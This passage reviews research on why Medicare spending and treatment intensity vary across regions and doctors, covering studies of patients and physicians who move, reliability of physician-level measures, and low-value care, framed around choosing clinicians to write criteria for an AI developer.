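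But surveys measure illness crudely, and researchers who used the diagnoses on Medicare bills found that illness explained much more of the variation. One such study, by Reschovsky, Hadley and Romano, attributed 75 to 85 percent of the geographic variation to differences in health. Medicare spent nearly $14,000 per person in McAllen, Texas, in 2006, compared with $8,167 nationally, but the city no longer looked especially expensive in an analysis by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

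The Dartmouth researchers reply that diagnoses depend on doctors. A doctor who orders more heart tests finds more heart disease, so patients in high-intensity regions look sicker in billing records than equally healthy patients elsewhere. The Institute of Medicine's *Variation in Health Care Spending* (2013), which Congress requested, accepts that this bias exists but notes that nobody had measured how much it matters. Crude surveys understate the role of illness and billing records overstate it, so its true role is probably somewhere between the two sets of results.

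Sheiner (2014), in *Why the Geographic Variation in Health Care Spending Cannot Tell Us Much*, avoided using billing diagnoses by comparing state averages. Income and Medicare's local prices explained 22 percent of the variation in spending on hospitals and physicians among 48 states. Adding just the share of adults with diabetes raised this to 72 percent. When race, age and insurance coverage were also included, New York no longer looked expensive or Montana cheap, and the gap between the most and least expensive fifths of states fell from $2,431 per person to $348.

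Sheiner argues that a state's diabetes rate reflects things that an individual's records miss. Two 75-year-olds may both have diabetes, but the one from a state where people tend to develop it young has probably had it longer and may have other health problems that no survey covered.

The size of the effect is a problem for this argument. Sheiner estimates that raising a state's diabetes rate from 6 percent, as in Minnesota, to 12 percent, as in West Virginia, would raise Medicare spending by almost 40 percent. In a comment published with the paper, the economist David Cutler cites evidence that older people with diabetes cost at most about twice as much as similar people without it. If six more people in every hundred cost twice as much, average spending rises by about 6 percent. So most of the estimated effect must come from something else that varies with the diabetes rate.

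That could be poor health in general, as Sheiner believes, or practice style. Douglas Staiger, an economist who has often worked with Skinner and Fisher, makes this point in another comment. If doctors in unhealthy states treat everyone more intensively, controlling for the state's diabetes rate removes the effect of their practice along with the effect of illness. Sheiner concedes that the data can't rule out practice style, but adds that intensive practice may be a sensible response to a sicker population. Staiger's objection seems right about the regression, but it doesn't show that the 30 percent estimate is right, because that estimate assumes the spending gap is due to practice.

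Katherine Baicker and Amitabh Chandra found that states where Medicare spends more rank lower on quality measures such as the use of flu shots and beta blockers, cheap drugs that reduce deaths after a heart attack. Sheiner replies that many of these states, especially in the South, also have lower graduation rates and more teenage pregnancies, so high Medicare spending is unlikely to be the cause of their problems. Staiger notes that illness doesn't justify failing to give aspirin or beta blockers. In 2000–01, the share of heart attack patients who got a beta blocker within a day ranged from 50 percent in Arkansas to 86 percent in New Hampshire. Sheiner and Staiger can both be right, since Arkansas had a real shortfall in effective care but wouldn't necessarily have done better by spending less.

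Unmeasured illness could also have biased the 2003 results on survival. Suppose patients in intensive regions had started with a 5 percent higher risk of death that the researchers could not see, and the extra care had reduced that risk by 5 percent. The study would have found no difference between regions, even though the care was saving lives.

### Patients who fell ill far from home

One way around this is to find patients whose health is unrelated to the local style of care. *Returns to Local-Area Health Care Spending* (Doyle, 2011) studied visitors to Florida who had a medical emergency. Hospitals may build more intensive care units and hire more specialists because local residents are sick, but not in response to the health of tourists. Visitors who became ill in high-spending areas were significantly less likely to die than those who became ill in low-spending ones. The result also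 held among destinations that attract similar visitors, which suggests it wasn't just because healthier tourists choose more expensive places.

Skinner and Fisher reply that Doyle found no such benefit among Florida residents, a much larger group. This is a weak answer, because hidden differences in illness are most likely among residents, and Doyle studied visitors to avoid this problem. Skinner and Fisher argue more convincingly that intensive care may help in an emergency without helping people who live with a chronic illness for years. We can learn little from visitors' heart attacks about how often a doctor should see a stable patient with heart failure.

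Later work by Doyle and colleagues supports such a distinction. At a Brookings Institution discussion of Sheiner's paper, Orszag described an updated analysis that counted care after discharge as well as the hospital stay. Patients did better where hospitals spent more on the acute illness and worse where spending after discharge was higher. Total spending was unrelated to survival.

Two other studies found better survival at intensive hospitals. Amber Barnato and colleagues compared Pennsylvania hospitals by how often they used treatments such as ventilators, dialysis and feeding tubes. Older patients at the more intensive hospitals were more likely to be alive after 30 days, but the advantage was smaller at six months, and it came mainly from differences among hospitals at the low end of intensity. This suggests that doing very little lowers survival, and that going beyond a middle level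 of intensity adds little benefit.

Michael Ong and colleagues found that heart failure patients survived more often at the higher-spending hospitals among six in California. Skinner and Fisher checked this against records of 1.1 million heart attack patients. Higher spending was associated with better survival in the same six hospitals, had no relationship with survival across California, and was associated with worse survival nationally. Six hospitals are too few to generalize from, and unmeasured differences in how sick patients were could explain the national result.

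Peter Bach, a physician and health policy researcher, objected that end-of-life spending leaves out the patients whom treatment saved. Skinner and Fisher respond with an example. A hospital spends an average of $90,000 on each of 100 very ill patients, where the average hospital spends $60,000, and it saves three people who would have died elsewhere, at $180,000 each. Leaving out those three makes the hospital look cheaper, but the effect is small. Its spending on the patients who died would be 45 percent above average instead of 50. Giving the hospital credit for the three survivors would require measuring survival separately.

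Skinner and Fisher do show that end-of-life spending reflects a hospital's spending more generally. Across 144 large hospitals, it had a correlation of 0.85 with spending on heart attack patients, whom the researchers followed from admission whether or not they survived.

### Care after the hospital

A large part of Medicare's regional variation comes from post-acute care, which includes nursing facilities, rehabilitation and nurses' visits at home after a hospital stay. People who disagree about the role of illness assume they are arguing about what doctors do in clinics and hospitals. The Concord Coalition's *Geographic Variation in Health Care Spending* reports an Institute of Medicine finding that eliminating differences in post-acute care would remove about 73 percent of the geographic variation in Medicare spending. In MedPAC's figures, which are adjusted for prices and health, metropolitan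 areas near the top of the range used twice as much post-acute care per person as areas near the bottom, but only about 1.2 times as much inpatient or outpatient care.

MedPAC also suspected that some of the billing for home care and medical equipment was fraudulent. Bills for care that nobody received would raise a region's spending without improving anyone's health, but they aren't evidence that the region's cardiologists order too many tests.

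In a response excerpted on the blog Healthcare Economist, Fisher and Skinner agree that post-acute care is the largest component of the variation that remains after adjustment, and add that it has been a major source of growth in spending. The finding is consistent with their account of the 1990s, when hospital days, visits and tests made up most of the difference between their patient groups, but it means that a region's total spending is a poor measure of its doctors' practice style.

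### Why the Institute of Medicine rejected regional payment

The Institute of Medicine wrote its report after Congress asked for advice on a proposed "value index" for Medicare. Members of Congress from low-cost regions had proposed the index during the debate over health reform. It would have raised Medicare's payments in regions that delivered good value and cut them elsewhere.

The committee confirmed that the regional differences are real. Of the regions in the most expensive fifth in 1992, 69 percent were still in it in 2010, which chance alone would not produce. But the committee also found that spending and use of care varied substantially within regions. Among the 306 hospital referral regions, an area near the top of the range spent 42 percent more per Medicare patient than one near the bottom, and among the smaller hospital service areas the difference was 47 percent. *Geographic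 Variation in Medicare Services* (Newhouse and Garber, 2013), written by the committee's chairs, reports that providers within the same area also behave quite differently from one another.

Skinner and Fisher give the example of two Los Angeles hospitals, Cedars-Sinai and UCLA, that both rank high in their use of intensive care for dying patients. At Cedars-Sinai, 18 percent of dementia patients reportedly had a feeding tube, compared with none at UCLA. Clinicians generally regard feeding tubes as a sign of poor care for these patients. Knowing how intensively the region or either hospital treats patients would not have predicted this difference.

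Regions also do not treat all groups of patients with equal intensity. A region's Medicare spending had a correlation of only about 0.1 with its spending on privately insured patients, which is odd if local doctors generally do more. Prices explain part of this. The committee attributed 70 percent of the variation in private spending to differences in how much providers charge above their costs, so private spending can be high where doctors do relatively little. Skinner and Fisher cite a correlation of 0.47 between a region's Medicare spending on physicians and its rate of cesarean sections, which suggests a loosely shared style of practice.

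The committee's report, subtitled *Target Decision Making, Not Geography*, concluded that Medicare should not set payments by region. A regional value index would cut the fees of an efficient clinic in Miami because its neighbors are wasteful, and raise those of a wasteful clinic in Minneapolis. It would also give neither clinic much reason to change, since one clinic has little effect on a regional average. The committee wanted payment reforms to apply instead to doctors, hospitals and medical groups, because they decide on treatment.

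Fisher and Skinner agreed with all five of the committee's recommendations and had opposed the value index in 2010. They disliked the subtitle because they feared it would cast doubt on regional efforts to improve care.

### Judging a practice style by its spending

By this point the two sides disagreed less about the facts than their papers' titles suggest. Regions and hospitals that spend more do not reliably provide better care. Staiger plotted hospitals that had treated at least 200 Medicare heart attack patients in 2007–09. Average spending over the following year ranged from about $30,000 to $60,000 per patient, and the share who died ranged from 20 to 45 percent. There was little relationship between the two, even after adjusting for patients' risk. Skinner and Fisher conclude that what a hospital spends money on matters much more than how much it spends.

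The same evidence doesn't show that a region's style of practice is wrong because it is expensive. The region may have sicker patients or more home-care fraud, or its hospitals may be unusually good at treating emergencies. Skinner and Fisher likewise say their measures can't show that a particular expensive hospital provides below-average care.

So a developer can't use Medicare spending in Miami and Minneapolis to decide which city's cardiologist should write the criteria. The choice should matter little for effective care, where both doctors ought to write the same criteria, but it could matter a lot for supply-sensitive care.

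## Patients and doctors who move

In 2010, Medicare spent $14,423 on the average patient in Miami and $7,819 on the average patient in Minneapolis, according to *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care* (Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams, 2016). Miami's patients may be sicker, its doctors may prefer to do more, or its hospitals may be run in a way that leads any doctor there to do more. If Miami's doctors prefer to do more, the criteria a Miami cardiologist writes for an AI developer will probably reflect that preference. If the hospitals are responsible, the same cardiologist might write different criteria after a year in Minneapolis.

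Patients, doctors and hospitals all differ between the two cities, so maps and outcome comparisons can't settle the question. People who move are more informative, because a move changes some of these factors while the others stay the same.

### How a move separates the person from the place

A patient who moves from Miami to Minneapolis brings along a weak heart and a dislike of hospitals, but leaves behind Miami's doctors, clinics and customs. If Miami's patients were the whole reason for its high spending, this patient would use as much care after the move as before. If the place were the whole reason, the patient's use of care would drop at once by the full difference between the cities. Most results fall somewhere in between, and researchers measure where:

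place share = jump in use at the move ÷ gap between the two regions' averages
patient share = 1 − place share

Suppose the average patient uses $10,000 of care a year in one region and $6,000 in another, a gap of $4,000. Some patients move from each region to the other.

| | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the low-use to the high-use region | $6,500 | $9,000 | +$2,500 |
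| From the high-use to the low-use region | $9,000 | $7,500 | −$1,500 |

The rise is larger than the fall because, in this example, moving itself adds $500 a year to everyone's care, perhaps because new doctors repeat old tests. Taking half the difference between the two changes removes the $500:

jump due to place = (2,500 + 1,500) ÷ 2 = $2,000
place share = 2,000 ÷ 4,000 = 0.5

The place therefore accounts for half of the gap and the patients for the other half. The people who left the high-use region already cost less than its average before they moved, but this doesn't affect the result because the calculation uses only changes in cost.

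Finkelstein and colleagues apply the same idea to all 306 hospital referral regions at once. They model the logarithm of use, so they assume that a place raises or lowers everyone's care by the same percentage. This is more realistic than assuming a fixed dollar amount, since a region that does more tests will usually add more to sick people's bills than to healthy people's.

"Place" here covers everything that differs between a patient's old and new locations. If a retiree's new neighbors all see a cardiologist every year and the retiree starts going too, the extra visits count as an effect of place, even though no doctor suggested them.

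In the same calculation for doctors who move, the jump includes the effect of different patients as well as different colleagues and equipment, and the part that doesn't change is the doctor's own practice style. So the patient share from a study of moving patients and the doctor share from a study of moving doctors need not add up to the whole gap.

### Patients who move

Finkelstein and colleagues followed Medicare patients from 1998 to 2008, including about half a million who moved once from one region to another. They adjusted spending for local prices to measure the amount of care. After the move, patients' use of care jumped about halfway to the new region's average and then stayed flat for up to nine years.

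In the full model, patients accounted for 47 percent of the difference between regions above and below the median for use. Their share was 39 to 44 percent in comparisons of more extreme groups of regions, and only 30 percent between Miami and Minneapolis.

These results fall between two other accounts of the spending gap. In Skinner and Fisher's surveys, health and income left most of the gap unexplained, while Sheiner thought that differences between populations might explain nearly all of it.

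The study also measured the bias in billing diagnoses, whose size was unknown when the Institute of Medicine wrote its report. Moving shouldn't suddenly give a patient new chronic illnesses, so if the number of diagnoses in a patient's records jumps on arrival in a region with more intensive care, the jump mostly reflects how doctors there look for and record disease. By this method, about half of the regional variation in recorded health came from local diagnosis habits. After correcting for this bias, differences in health could account for about a quarter of the regional variation in use of care, or roughly half of the share attributed to patients. The rest of that share may reflect patients' preferences or illness that the records miss.

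Patients accounted for 71 percent of the regional difference in emergency room visits but only 9 percent of the difference in diagnostic tests. This makes sense because people usually decide for themselves whether to go to an emergency room, while doctors decide which tests to run.

The usual estimate, that differences among patients explain 40 to 50 percent of geographic variation, is based on the logarithm of care use, which gives more weight to differences among people who use little care. In dollar terms, regional differences would shrink by only 27 percent if patients were alike everywhere, and by 72 percent if places were alike. The dollar figures are more relevant to Medicare's budget, and they mean that doctors and hospitals could account for more of the variation.

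The share of variation attributed to place includes the effect of any hospitals that a region sensibly built for a sicker population, so a large share doesn't prove waste.

### Cardiologists who move

The place share combines the effects of doctors and their surroundings, so separating the two requires data on doctors who move. Molitor (2016), in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, studied 19,945 cardiologists who treated Medicare patients for heart attacks between 1998 and 2012. Of these, 3,089 moved to another region.

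A cardiologist can treat a heart attack with drugs first and wait to see how the patient responds, or can go straight to cardiac catheterization, threading a thin tube into the heart's arteries to find the blockage. Molitor found that an average of 43 percent of patients had a catheterization within two days, and that the rate was about 10 percentage points higher in regions at the 75th percentile than in regions at the 25th. Heart attacks suit this kind of study because patients can't choose among cardiologists and usually get whichever one is on call.

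When cardiologists moved, their catheterization rates changed by about two-thirds of a point for every percentage point of difference between the old region and the new one. For example, a cardiologist who catheterizes 50 percent of patients, the average for the region, and moves to a region where the average is 40 percent would end up at about 43 percent. When Molitor compared hospitals instead of regions, the change was 0.78 points per point of difference. Most of the regional difference in catheterization rates therefore seems to come from the setting, and about a third or less from the cardiologists.

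The whole change happened within the first year, and the cardiologists did not drift any further toward local practice over the following years. Such an immediate change looks more like a response to the new hospital's routines, equipment and colleagues than like gradual learning. An established theory held that doctors learn a style in training and revise it gradually as they see how their new colleagues' patients do, but in that case the change should have grown over time.

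Missing equipment is not the main explanation. About 89 percent of the patients were in hospitals that had a catheterization laboratory, and the results changed little when the analysis was restricted to those hospitals. Doctors who moved to less intensive hospitals also changed their style less than doctors who moved to more intensive ones. If a lack of laboratories were driving the results, the doctors who moved to less intensive hospitals should have changed more.

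A Swedish study by Avdic, Ivets and colleagues (2023), *Providers, peers and patients*, found something similar for stents, the small tubes that hold an artery open. Cardiologists who changed hospitals quickly adapted their choice of stent to the new setting.

### Separating doctors from patients and hospitals

Cardiologists are unusual. Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues (2024), in *Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization*, studied doctors of every specialty, using Medicare records from 1998 to 2013 that included about 75,000 doctors and 650,000 patients who moved. Their basic unit is the encounter, meaning all the care one doctor provides or orders for one patient in a year.

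When these doctors moved, the amount of care they used per patient shifted only about 40 percent of the way from the old region's level to the new region's.

It would be wrong to conclude that doctors cause 60 percent of regional variation. A region's total also depends on how many different doctors each patient sees, which a comparison of care per patient leaves out. A doctor might also keep a high average after a move by attracting the same kind of demanding patient in both places. The researchers therefore built a model that uses both kinds of move, along with the fact that many patients see several doctors and every doctor sees many patients. In simplified form:

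log of care in an encounter = patient effect + doctor effect + place effect + chance

A separate equation predicts how many doctors each patient sees. After estimating all these effects, the researchers could calculate how much the gap between high-use and low-use regions would shrink if they made each effect equal everywhere, one after another.

| Percent of the gap due to | All care | Primary care | Cardiology |
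|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' style within their specialty | 20 | 19 | 3 |
| Mix of specialties | 15 | n/a | n/a |
| Patients | 46 | 51 | 13 |
| Practice environment | 13 | 26 | 82 |
| Which patients see which doctors | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Doctors explain 35 percent of the gap for all care. About three-fifths of that comes from differences in style between doctors of the same specialty. The rest arises because some regions have more specialists, who tend to do more than primary care doctors. The patient share is close to the 47 percent in the earlier study. The practice environment includes hospital capacity, ownership, competition and local norms.

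Doctors' share is probably higher than 35 percent, because the model assumes that doctors have no effect on how many other doctors their patients see. A family doctor who refers every patient with chest pain to a cardiologist creates many additional encounters, which the model counts as an effect of the environment. If doctors caused all of the environment's apparent effect on the number of encounters, their share would be 68 percent. The true share is presumably in between, since referrals depend on doctors but travel times and waiting lists mostly don't.

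Doctors can also have a large effect on how much care a patient gets. If two regions had the same patients and hospitals, but one had doctors at the 90th percentile of regional intensity and the other had doctors at the 10th, patients in the first would get 33 percent more care per encounter. Actual regions differ less because places with intensive doctors tend to have environments that reduce care per encounter, though patients there also see more doctors.

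This is another reason not to judge a region's doctors by its total use of care. New Orleans and Manhattan use nearly the same amount of care per patient, but doctors' estimated intensity is very low in New Orleans and very high in Manhattan. McAllen, Texas, notorious for its high spending, has less intensive doctors than most places that use as much care.

### Why cardiology differs

In cardiology, doctors' style explains only 3 percent of the gap between regions, and the practice environment explains 82 percent. Badinski and colleagues suggest that cardiologists depend more on expensive facilities, such as catheterization laboratories, than primary care doctors do. This may be part of the reason, but Molitor found that cardiologists who moved adapted about as much when the analysis covered only hospitals with a laboratory. These hospitals can still differ in who staffs the laboratory at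 night, or in whether the emergency room calls the catheterization team before the cardiologist has seen the patient.

The breakdown of the 82 percent suggests another reason. The environment's effect on how many cardiologists patients see in a year accounts for 78 percentage points, and what happens in each encounter accounts for only about 5. Many older people never see a cardiologist, so regional differences in cardiology depend heavily on which patients see one at all. That depends on other doctors' referrals and on how many cardiologists practice nearby.

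The 3 percent figure concerns only regional averages, so it isn't evidence that cardiologists agree with each other. It does suggest that choosing a cardiologist from a low-use region is an unreliable way to get a conservative one.

### Who chooses to move

All of these studies assume that nothing else changes when someone moves in a way related to the destination. If people in Minneapolis who develop serious heart disease move to Miami for treatment, their use of care will rise because they are sick, but the calculation will attribute the rise to Miami.

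In a national survey cited by Finkelstein and colleagues, 31 percent of older people who moved said they did so to be near their children, and 13 percent gave health problems or services as the reason. Moves prompted by illness cause bias only if sicker people favor high-use regions. If illness is equally common among people moving in both directions, its effect cancels out, like the $500 in the example.

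There is some evidence that changes in patients' health before they moved did not distort the results. If patients' health had gradually declined before they moved to high-use regions, their use of care would have risen before the move. It did rise, but only slightly, and the results held up when the researchers used only the years just before and after the move. A sudden illness should cause a spike in use that fades as the patient recovers, but use stayed flat. Excluding moves to Florida, Arizona and California, where many people retire, also made little difference.

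Patients might also carry habits with them. Someone used to Miami's frequent checkups may keep asking for them after moving to Minneapolis, and part of the "patient" share would then be a leftover effect of Miami. Such habits should fade over time, causing patients' use of care to keep drifting toward the new region's average, but the study found no such drift. However, it covers only people aged 65 and over, so it can't rule out habits they formed decades earlier.

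Doctors' reasons for moving are more of a problem, because a doctor who is unhappy with a hospital's approach may choose a new hospital that suits them better. According to a report cited by Badinski and colleagues, doctors most often move for money, because they are dissatisfied with their current practice, or after a major change in their personal lives.

Molitor tested for this by comparing cardiologists who started in the same region and later moved to different ones. Before moving, those headed for more aggressive regions were no more aggressive than the others. This is good evidence that cardiologists don't choose regions to match how they already practice. But the test would miss a cardiologist who had always wanted to catheterize more patients and moved because the old hospital prevented it. That doctor's catheterization rate would jump at the move, and it would look as if the new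 setting had changed the doctor's judgment.

Doctors who move also aren't typical. The cardiologists who moved had a median age of about 41, compared with 47 for those who stayed. Across all specialties, younger doctors adapted faster, but older ones eventually adapted about as much. Weighting the movers to resemble other doctors barely changed the results.

*Physician Group Influences on Treatment Intensity and Health* (Doyle and Staiger, 2021) avoided some of these problems by studying internists who changed medical groups but stayed at the same hospital, with the same beds and equipment. (This is Becky Staiger, not Douglas Staiger.) Their patients looked similar before and after the change. When internists joined a group that spent 10 percent more per patient, their own spending rose almost immediately by about 2.7 percent. A simpler calculation attributed 14 percent of the difference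 in treatment intensity between groups at the same hospital to the groups themselves and 86 percent to their doctors.

Some of that change may be in billing. Much of it came from higher-priced services, including visits that the doctors billed as longer or more complex, and the researchers can't tell how much the care itself changed. They detected no effect on deaths or readmissions. They also acknowledge that some doctors may switch groups because they want to practice differently.

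### Whether the setting changes what doctors believe

A shortage of beds or laboratory time can limit what doctors do, but a cardiologist might set those limits aside when writing criteria for an AI model. If the setting also changes what doctors think is right, they will write the local standard into the criteria without noticing.

The best evidence on this from doctors who moved comes from exams. Weng, Van Parys and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists*, followed American internists who took their certification exam in 2002 and a second exam about ten years later. By then, 2,714 were practicing outside the region where they had trained. The researchers looked at questions whose correct answer was the least intensive option, such as watching and waiting. The second exam had an average of 16 such questions.

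Among internists with the same score on such questions in 2002, those who had moved to the most intensive fifth of regions scored 0.22 standard deviations lower on the second exam than those who had moved to the least intensive fifth. That puts them at the 44th percentile instead of the 53rd. One standard deviation is about 13 percent of the questions, so the difference is roughly half a question out of 16.

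Internists who stayed in the region where they trained showed no such pattern. This fits the idea that doctors absorb local norms. Those who stayed would have absorbed them before the first exam, and the comparison adjusts for scores on that exam.

But the internists who moved to intensive regions also did worse on the exam as a whole, by 0.21 standard deviations. If they had simply come to favor intensive care, they should have lost points mainly on the conservative questions, so the broader decline suggests that something else also affected their scores. Busy practices in those regions may leave less time to study, or doctors whose knowledge was slipping may have been more likely to take jobs there. Molitor could check for a trend before the move, but these researchers couldn't because they had only two exams per doctor. The study is therefore suggestive evidence that a setting changes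 doctors' judgment, and the effect it found is small.

Other evidence also suggests that doctors' beliefs matter. Badinski and colleagues estimated that doctors treated patients more intensively in regions where more doctors recommended aggressive care for patients described in a survey. This finding doesn't show where the beliefs came from. A practice style that a doctor keeps after changing jobs could come from temperament or from an earlier hospital. Training may matter less than one would expect. In a study of cesarean sections cited by Doyle and Staiger, doctors' residency programs explained only about 2 percent of the variation.

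A doctor's habits thus depend partly on where the doctor works, and how much depends on the kind of care. Ten cardiologists from one hospital would probably agree with each other more than ten from different hospitals, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that they are right. A cardiologist who moves changes practice within a year, but a rubric can't adapt in this way. A criterion written on the assumption that a catheterization team is always available will reward the same advice for a patient who lives three hours from the nearest one.

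Still, most of the variation between doctors is within regions. Badinski and colleagues estimate that a region whose doctors are one standard deviation more intensive than average for their specialties uses about 11 percent more care per encounter. An individual doctor one standard deviation above the specialty average uses about twice as much care as that average. Some of the spread between individual doctors is estimation error, because many have few patients in the data, but regional differences would matter as much as differences within regions only if error accounted for nearly all of that spread.

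## Doctors compared within one city or organization

Two cardiologists in the same city work near the same hospitals, under the same local prices, and with patients from many of the same neighborhoods. If one orders five times as many stress tests as the other, the city's health or its supply of hospital beds can't explain the difference. Comparing doctors within one city or organization therefore removes much of what makes regional comparisons hard to interpret. It is also closer to the choice an AI developer faces, because developers hire individual doctors to write criteria.

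Comparing doctors within one city or organization still has two difficulties. Some doctors see sicker patients than others, so a cardiologist with a reputation for taking hard cases may have good reason to order more tests. Also, a region's rate covers thousands of patients, but one doctor may see only twenty with a given condition in a year, so two doctors who practice the same way can have different rates by chance.

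### Separating style from luck

Suppose the spine surgeons in a city operate on an average of 40 percent of patients with a certain kind of back pain. Their true rates, meaning the rates they would show over a very large number of such patients, have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If a surgeon whose true rate is 40 percent sees only ten of these patients, chance alone gives the observed rate a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 10), or about 15.5 points, which is larger than the 10-point standard deviation of the true rates. With 100 patients, the standard deviation due to chance falls to about 4.9 points.

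Reliability measures how much of the observed variation between doctors is real:

reliability = variance of doctors' true rates ÷ (variance of doctors' true rates + chance variance in one doctor's rate)

10 patients: 100 ÷ (100 + 240) = 0.29
100 patients: 100 ÷ (100 + 24) = 0.81

The score runs from 0, where a ranking of the surgeons would be pure luck, to 1, where luck would play no part. *Physician Practice Pattern Variations in Common Clinical Scenarios* (Song, Kannan and colleagues, 2022) counts scores above 0.7 as high and scores from 0.4 to 0.7 as acceptable.

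Reliability also determines how seriously to take an unusual rate. The best estimate of a surgeon's true rate is the group average plus the reliability times the surgeon's distance from that average. For a surgeon who operated on 7 of 10 patients, the estimate is 40 + 0.29 × 30, or about 49 percent. For one who operated on 70 of 100, it is about 64 percent. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and the random-effects models in this research do it automatically, so doctors with few patients are less likely to look extreme.

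However, high reliability doesn't show that the doctor is the cause. If colleagues send one surgeon all their worst cases, that surgeon will have a high rate year after year, and the measure will be very reliable.

### Specialists in five American cities

Song and colleagues used insurance claims from 2016 to 2019 to compare 8,788 specialists in seven fields, about two-thirds of all such specialists in five metropolitan areas. They chose 14 situations in which guidelines and earlier research indicate which decision is better for most patients. For example, several trials have found that arthroscopy (keyhole surgery on a joint) doesn't help people with arthritis, so the team counted how many patients with newly diagnosed hip or knee arthritis had the procedure within a year. Nine of the 14 measures follow definitions that American health agencies and insurers already use. When the researchers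 checked a random subset of patients against medical records, the results almost always matched.

For each measure, the researchers left out doctors with fewer than ten patients. Their model adjusted for patients' age, sex, recorded illnesses and neighborhood, and shrank each doctor's rate toward the local average. They then divided the doctors in each city into fifths, from most to least appropriate care. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest of the five cities' averages.

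| Measure | Most appropriate fifth | Least appropriate fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Stress tests per 100 patient-years, stable coronary disease | 5.4 to 7.4 | 21.7 to 37.2 |
| Coronary patients taking a statin | 54 to 71% | 31 to 43% |
| Lung function test for chronic lung disease | 88 to 99% | 34 to 59% |
| Cesarean delivery in low-risk pregnancies | 5 to 17% | 51 to 62% |
| Arthroscopy for new hip or knee arthritis | 2 to 3% | 26 to 31% |
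| Spinal fusion for low back pain | 6 to 23% | 57 to 79% |

(A hundred patient-years could be a hundred patients followed for one year each.)

Doctors of the same specialty in the same city can differ widely. In the city with the widest gap in stress testing, the fifth of cardiologists whose practice was least appropriate ordered 37.2 tests per 100 patient-years, while the fifth whose practice was most appropriate ordered 6.6. Adjusting for differences between their patients reduced the gap from 30.6 tests to 25.4.

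That figure is partly luck, because the team calculated the averages from the same data it used to rank the doctors, and the bottom group probably includes some cardiologists who had an unlucky few years. The average reliability of the stress-test measure was between 0.72 and 0.87, depending on the city. If it was 0.8 here, the gap in new data would be about 0.8 × 25.4, or 20 tests, still three times the best fifth's rate.

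Chance therefore explains little of the difference between doctors, but differences between their patients could explain more. Claims don't record what a patient wanted, or how bad the chest pain was before the test. They can also make the wrong doctor look responsible. A cardiologist whose patients seldom take statins may leave those prescriptions to family doctors. For these reasons, Song and colleagues advise caution in comparing individual doctors.

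Doctors who gave more appropriate care were not consistently cheaper, so a specialist's spending, like a region's, is a poor indicator of how appropriate the care is. In the one city where the researchers knew each doctor's organization, doctors in the same organization differed more from each other than the organizations' averages did.

### Low-value services and what a CV reveals

Primary care doctors vary too. In *Analysis of Physician Variation in Provision of Low-Value Services*, Schwartz, Jena and colleagues (2019) followed 3.2 million Medicare patients of 41,773 generalists from 2008 to 2013. They counted how often patients received 17 services that do little good in certain circumstances, such as prostate cancer screening in men 75 or older, or a scan in the first weeks of ordinary back pain.

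The average was 33 such services per 100 patients a year. In the raw data, doctors at the 90th percentile provided 3.5 times as many as doctors at the 10th. After the team adjusted for chance, differences between regions and measured differences between patients, the ratio was 2.0 within a region, or about 44 services against 22, and 1.6 within a single organization. Leaving out the adjustment for patients' chronic illnesses barely changed these ratios, so illness is unlikely to explain much of the remaining variation.

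In Schwartz and colleagues' data, organizations' averages differed somewhat more than doctors within an organization did, the reverse of what Song and colleagues found. The difference in the organizations' size may explain this. Schwartz's organizations had an average of six doctors in the data, while Song's comparison covered mostly health systems, which tend to be much larger, so averaging evens out more of the differences among their doctors.

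Schwartz and colleagues then tried to predict which doctors would provide more low-value care, using their age, sex, medical school, academic rank, publications, research grants, payments from drug and device companies, and number of patients. Together, these characteristics accounted for only 4.4 percent of the variation between doctors in a region and 1.4 percent within an organization. If all doctors in a region were the same in these respects, the standard deviation would fall from 8.8 services per 100 patients to about 8.6.

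A few characteristics mattered on average. Full professors provided 4.8 fewer low-value services per 100 patients than doctors in the same region with no academic post. But only one doctor in 200 was a full professor, and among doctors in the same organization the gap shrank to about one service per 100 patients, which could be due to chance. A developer who recruits distinguished doctors may get slightly more conservative ones, but can't tell much about how any one doctor practices from their honors.

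Personality tests don't seem to explain much of the variation between doctors either. Shashar, Ellen and colleagues (*The Hidden Influences*, 2025) gave 146 primary care doctors in southern Israel questionnaires on risk-taking, tolerance for ambiguity, stress from uncertainty, fear of malpractice claims, and empathy. The answers explained about 2 percent of the variation in how much the doctors used tests, scans and referrals. Everything the team measured, including the patients and the clinics, explained about 40 percent. The researchers suggest that questionnaires may be a bad way to measure these traits.

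Some evidence suggests that low-value care is concentrated among particular kinds of doctors. According to *Primary Care Physician Characteristics and Low-Value Care Provision in Japan*, 10 percent of doctors accounted for nearly half of the total use of ten low-value services, and these doctors were more likely to be older and to lack board certification. But they were also more likely to have many patients, and a doctor who sees more people will provide more of almost every service.

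### The same doctor over ten years and over one shift

A doctor can be said to have a practice style only if their habits stay fairly stable from year to year. *Medical Practice Variation Among Primary Care Physicians* (Shashar, Ellen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by the same Israeli team, tracked 251 doctors in one region over about a decade. Their health plan paid them by the number of patients on their lists, so they gained little by ordering or withholding tests.

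For 14 services, the coefficient of variation averaged 75 percent between doctors and 26 percent for a single doctor over the years. Chest X-rays were typical, at 57 and 19 percent. Vitamin D tests were an exception, at 93 and 81 percent, perhaps because testing became more popular with everyone during the decade.

Doctors who used a lot of one service also tended to use a lot of the others. The agreement between their rankings on the 14 services was 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But this figure appears to describe each doctor's average rank, and averaging over 14 services smooths out a lot of disagreement. If so, the agreement between any two services would be only about 0.53. That would be weaker evidence of level noise, because a doctor could still order many scans but make few referrals.

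The study also adjusted only for patients' age, sex and neighborhood, not their diagnoses. A doctor whose patients were unusually sick would therefore appear to have a consistently intensive style over ten years.

Annual totals can't show occasion noise either, because inconsistent decisions can still add up to the same number of scans every year. Chang and Obermeyer (2020), in *Association of Clinical Characteristics With Variation in Emergency Physician Preferences for Patients*, examined decisions within single shifts. They studied 62 doctors and nearly 295,000 visits at one academic hospital's emergency department, where doctors chose their next patient from a screen showing each person's age, complaint and urgency.

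Doctors differed in which patients they picked. The 20% of doctors with the oldest patients saw people who were, on average, 1.8 years older than those seen by the 20% with the youngest. The age difference over a shift was larger, as patients whom doctors saw at the end were 5.1 years younger than those they saw at the start. Patients seen at the end also had about half the odds of being in the two most urgent categories.

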